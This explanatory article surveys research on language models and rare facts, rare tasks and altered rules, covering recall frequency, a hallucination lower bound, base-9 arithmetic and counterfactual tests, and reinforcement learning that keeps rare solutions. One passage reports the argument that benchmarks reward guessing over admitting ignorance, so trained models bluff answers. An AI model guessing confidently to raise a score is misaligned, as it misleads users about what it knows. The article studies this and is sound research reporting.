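Clearer instructions also help with rare versions of a task. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), models received general task instructions that a model had worked out beforehand. The instructions improved decoding most for uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. If so, the models had trouble with rare shifts partly because they did not apply a procedure they were able to follow. Weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting, also benefited. The models named in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect in the leading systems of late 2026 is unclear.

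*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) runs a purer version of the test on small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models. The "cipher text" is a string of random letters, so all 26 shifts fit it equally well. Any consistent bias toward one shift must therefore come from the model.

### How often a fact appears and how often models recall it

A model can work out a cipher, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name and must have learned the date in training. McCoy and colleagues found that all five models they tested were much better at recalling birthdays when the name was a likely piece of text.

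Kandpal and colleagues measured this dependence using models with published training text. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

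These counts overestimate how often the text states a fact. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten matching documents may include only three or four that state the answer.

People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so questions about rare facts were not harder to understand. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, once on all of C4 and once without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions about common facts but made little difference for rare facts, which the first model seldom got right anyway. The second model also had 30 percent less training, which probably accounts for a small part of the drop.

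Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. Extrapolating this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. Giving the model the right Wikipedia paragraph worked far better and removed the disadvantage of rare facts, because the model could then use in-context learning instead of relying on its weights.

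That forecast assumed that models answer immediately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but fails to produce directly. In models built to reason before answering, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5 models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that direct answers missed, but at most 20 percent of the facts that weren't stored. A model may be able to derive some of those unstored facts from other knowledge. Across the leading models, 10 to 20 percent of all tested facts were accessible only through reasoning. A wrong answer given without reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a rare fact.

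Questions about common facts have become less useful for comparing models because, according to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), leading models increasingly give the same standard answers. The paper's test draws on documents that data filters would normally discard, and measures whether a model can recall several verified accounts of the same obscure fact.

### Facts seen only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that rare facts make some errors unavoidable for a certain kind of model. Their main example is again birthdays, because no pattern connects a name to a date.

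Suppose a model has learned to answer birthday questions with a date, and someone asks about a person who never appeared in its training data. If it guesses, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The probability of being asked about such a person is called the missing mass. By the Good–Turing estimate, it is about equal to the share of training examples that concern a person who appears exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the *singleton rate*. If this rate is 20 percent, the model should get about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. It may have memorised the birthdays of the people it saw once, so the errors need not be about them.

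The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, is the *miscalibration*, or how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training data. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and no miscalibration, the floor is about 18 percent for 100 million examples and 8 percent for one million. For 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than the singleton rate, so the formula gives no useful floor.

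The floor applies to *base models*, which have only been pretrained. Pretraining rewards calibration, so $\delta$ should be small for them. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text. Later training could make a model more like this system. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. They suggest telling models the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average if it answered.

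The argument covers only facts without a pattern, so it does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it can spell the word out. The argument also does not explain every invented fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the theory, points out that the titles of publications usually appear more than once, so making up references is not statistically necessary.

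The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as those facts appear in the training data, so it doesn't cover novel facts, such as the birthday of someone who became famous after training ended.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested how models handle new tasks by changing an assumption in each of eleven kinds of task that models did well on. One changed task was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 but the method of adding and carrying stays the same. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63 rather than the 62 of ordinary base 10, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over.

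There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 10, and a large training set could contain the sum of every pair. A model might therefore get these sums right from memory. If it has learned a general method, it should add about as well in base 9.

A low score could also mean that the model misunderstood the instructions or that the new version was harder. To rule out misunderstanding, Wu and colleagues added a simple *comprehension check* to each task. For arithmetic, they asked for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 28 is followed by 30. To keep the difficulty similar, they used bases close to 10 as well as base 16. They also compared bases 8 and 16, which are fairly common in computing, with the less common bases 9 and 11.

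Other tasks included a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. So their success on the originals depended partly on methods that didn't carry over.

The novelty of these tasks is doubtful. Wu and colleagues say that base-9 addition is not a new idea and that they do not guarantee its absence from the training data. McCoy and colleagues regard the results as a special case of their own finding that models do worse on rare tasks, which seems the safer interpretation. The scores do not show whether a model had seen a few base-9 sums, and so faced a rare task with a familiar method, or had seen none and had to recombine what it knew about carrying and number bases.

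The original tests are also less informative about newer models, which may have been trained on the data Wu and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers still use the idea. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, includes sums in the same four unusual bases.

### Altered facts in newer models

A similar test changes facts instead of rules. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gives models a database with false entries and asks questions that they should answer from the database alone. The table shows how much lower accuracy was with the altered database than with the original.

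| Question | GPT-5.4-Mini |
|---|---|
| Look up one entry | 0 points lower |
| Level 2, which needs more than a lookup | 10.1 points lower |
| Level 3, the hardest | 18.9 points lower |

If the database lists Paris under Italy, the model can report that correctly, but it may go back to treating Paris as French when it has to combine several entries to find Italy's largest city. Stronger models followed the database better in longer problems, but some difference remained.

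The gap that Wu and colleagues found in 2023 has therefore closed in at least one simple case, though this test changes the data rather than the method. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence about new rules, since the model isn't even told the goals of those games.

Some recent work uses "counterfactual" for a different skill. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do under a changed condition, but scored less than half when they first had to use the program's original behaviour to infer something hidden. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models on open-ended questions about the long-term consequences of an imagined change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six models but were far from perfect. Both tests require demanding chains of inference, so the low scores may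 reflect difficulty more than unfamiliarity.

### Rare and new solutions in a model's own answers

A language model trained to solve problems by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes rare correct solutions more likely or also produces new ones. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the same year that longer training on varied tasks enabled a model to solve problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The difference between the two results may be partly due to how long the training lasted. It is also hard to show that a solution is new, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.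 Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 0.3 percent.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, tries to keep rare solutions from disappearing. Instead of maximising the average reward, it considers every reward level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and the probability $p(\tau)$ that an attempt will exceed it, then maximises

$$\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

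The logarithm gives each level a weight of $1/p(\tau)$, so a level that one attempt in 1,000 exceeds counts 500 times as much as a level that half of them exceed. In practice, the weight cannot exceed the number of attempts per problem, so with 16 attempts it is at most 16.

In a maze task, the method learned from starting models that found a shortest path only once in 10,000 attempts, where standard methods failed to learn reliably. In a task of speeding up computer programs, 2.1 percent of the model's initial attempts were both correct and faster than the original program. Standard training led it to copy the original. With the new method, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast on average, although a single attempt was less likely to be correct. In both tasks, the models sometimes succeeded before this training began, so the gains show that reinforcement learning can build on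 very rare solutions, but not whether it can find solutions that were previously out of reach.
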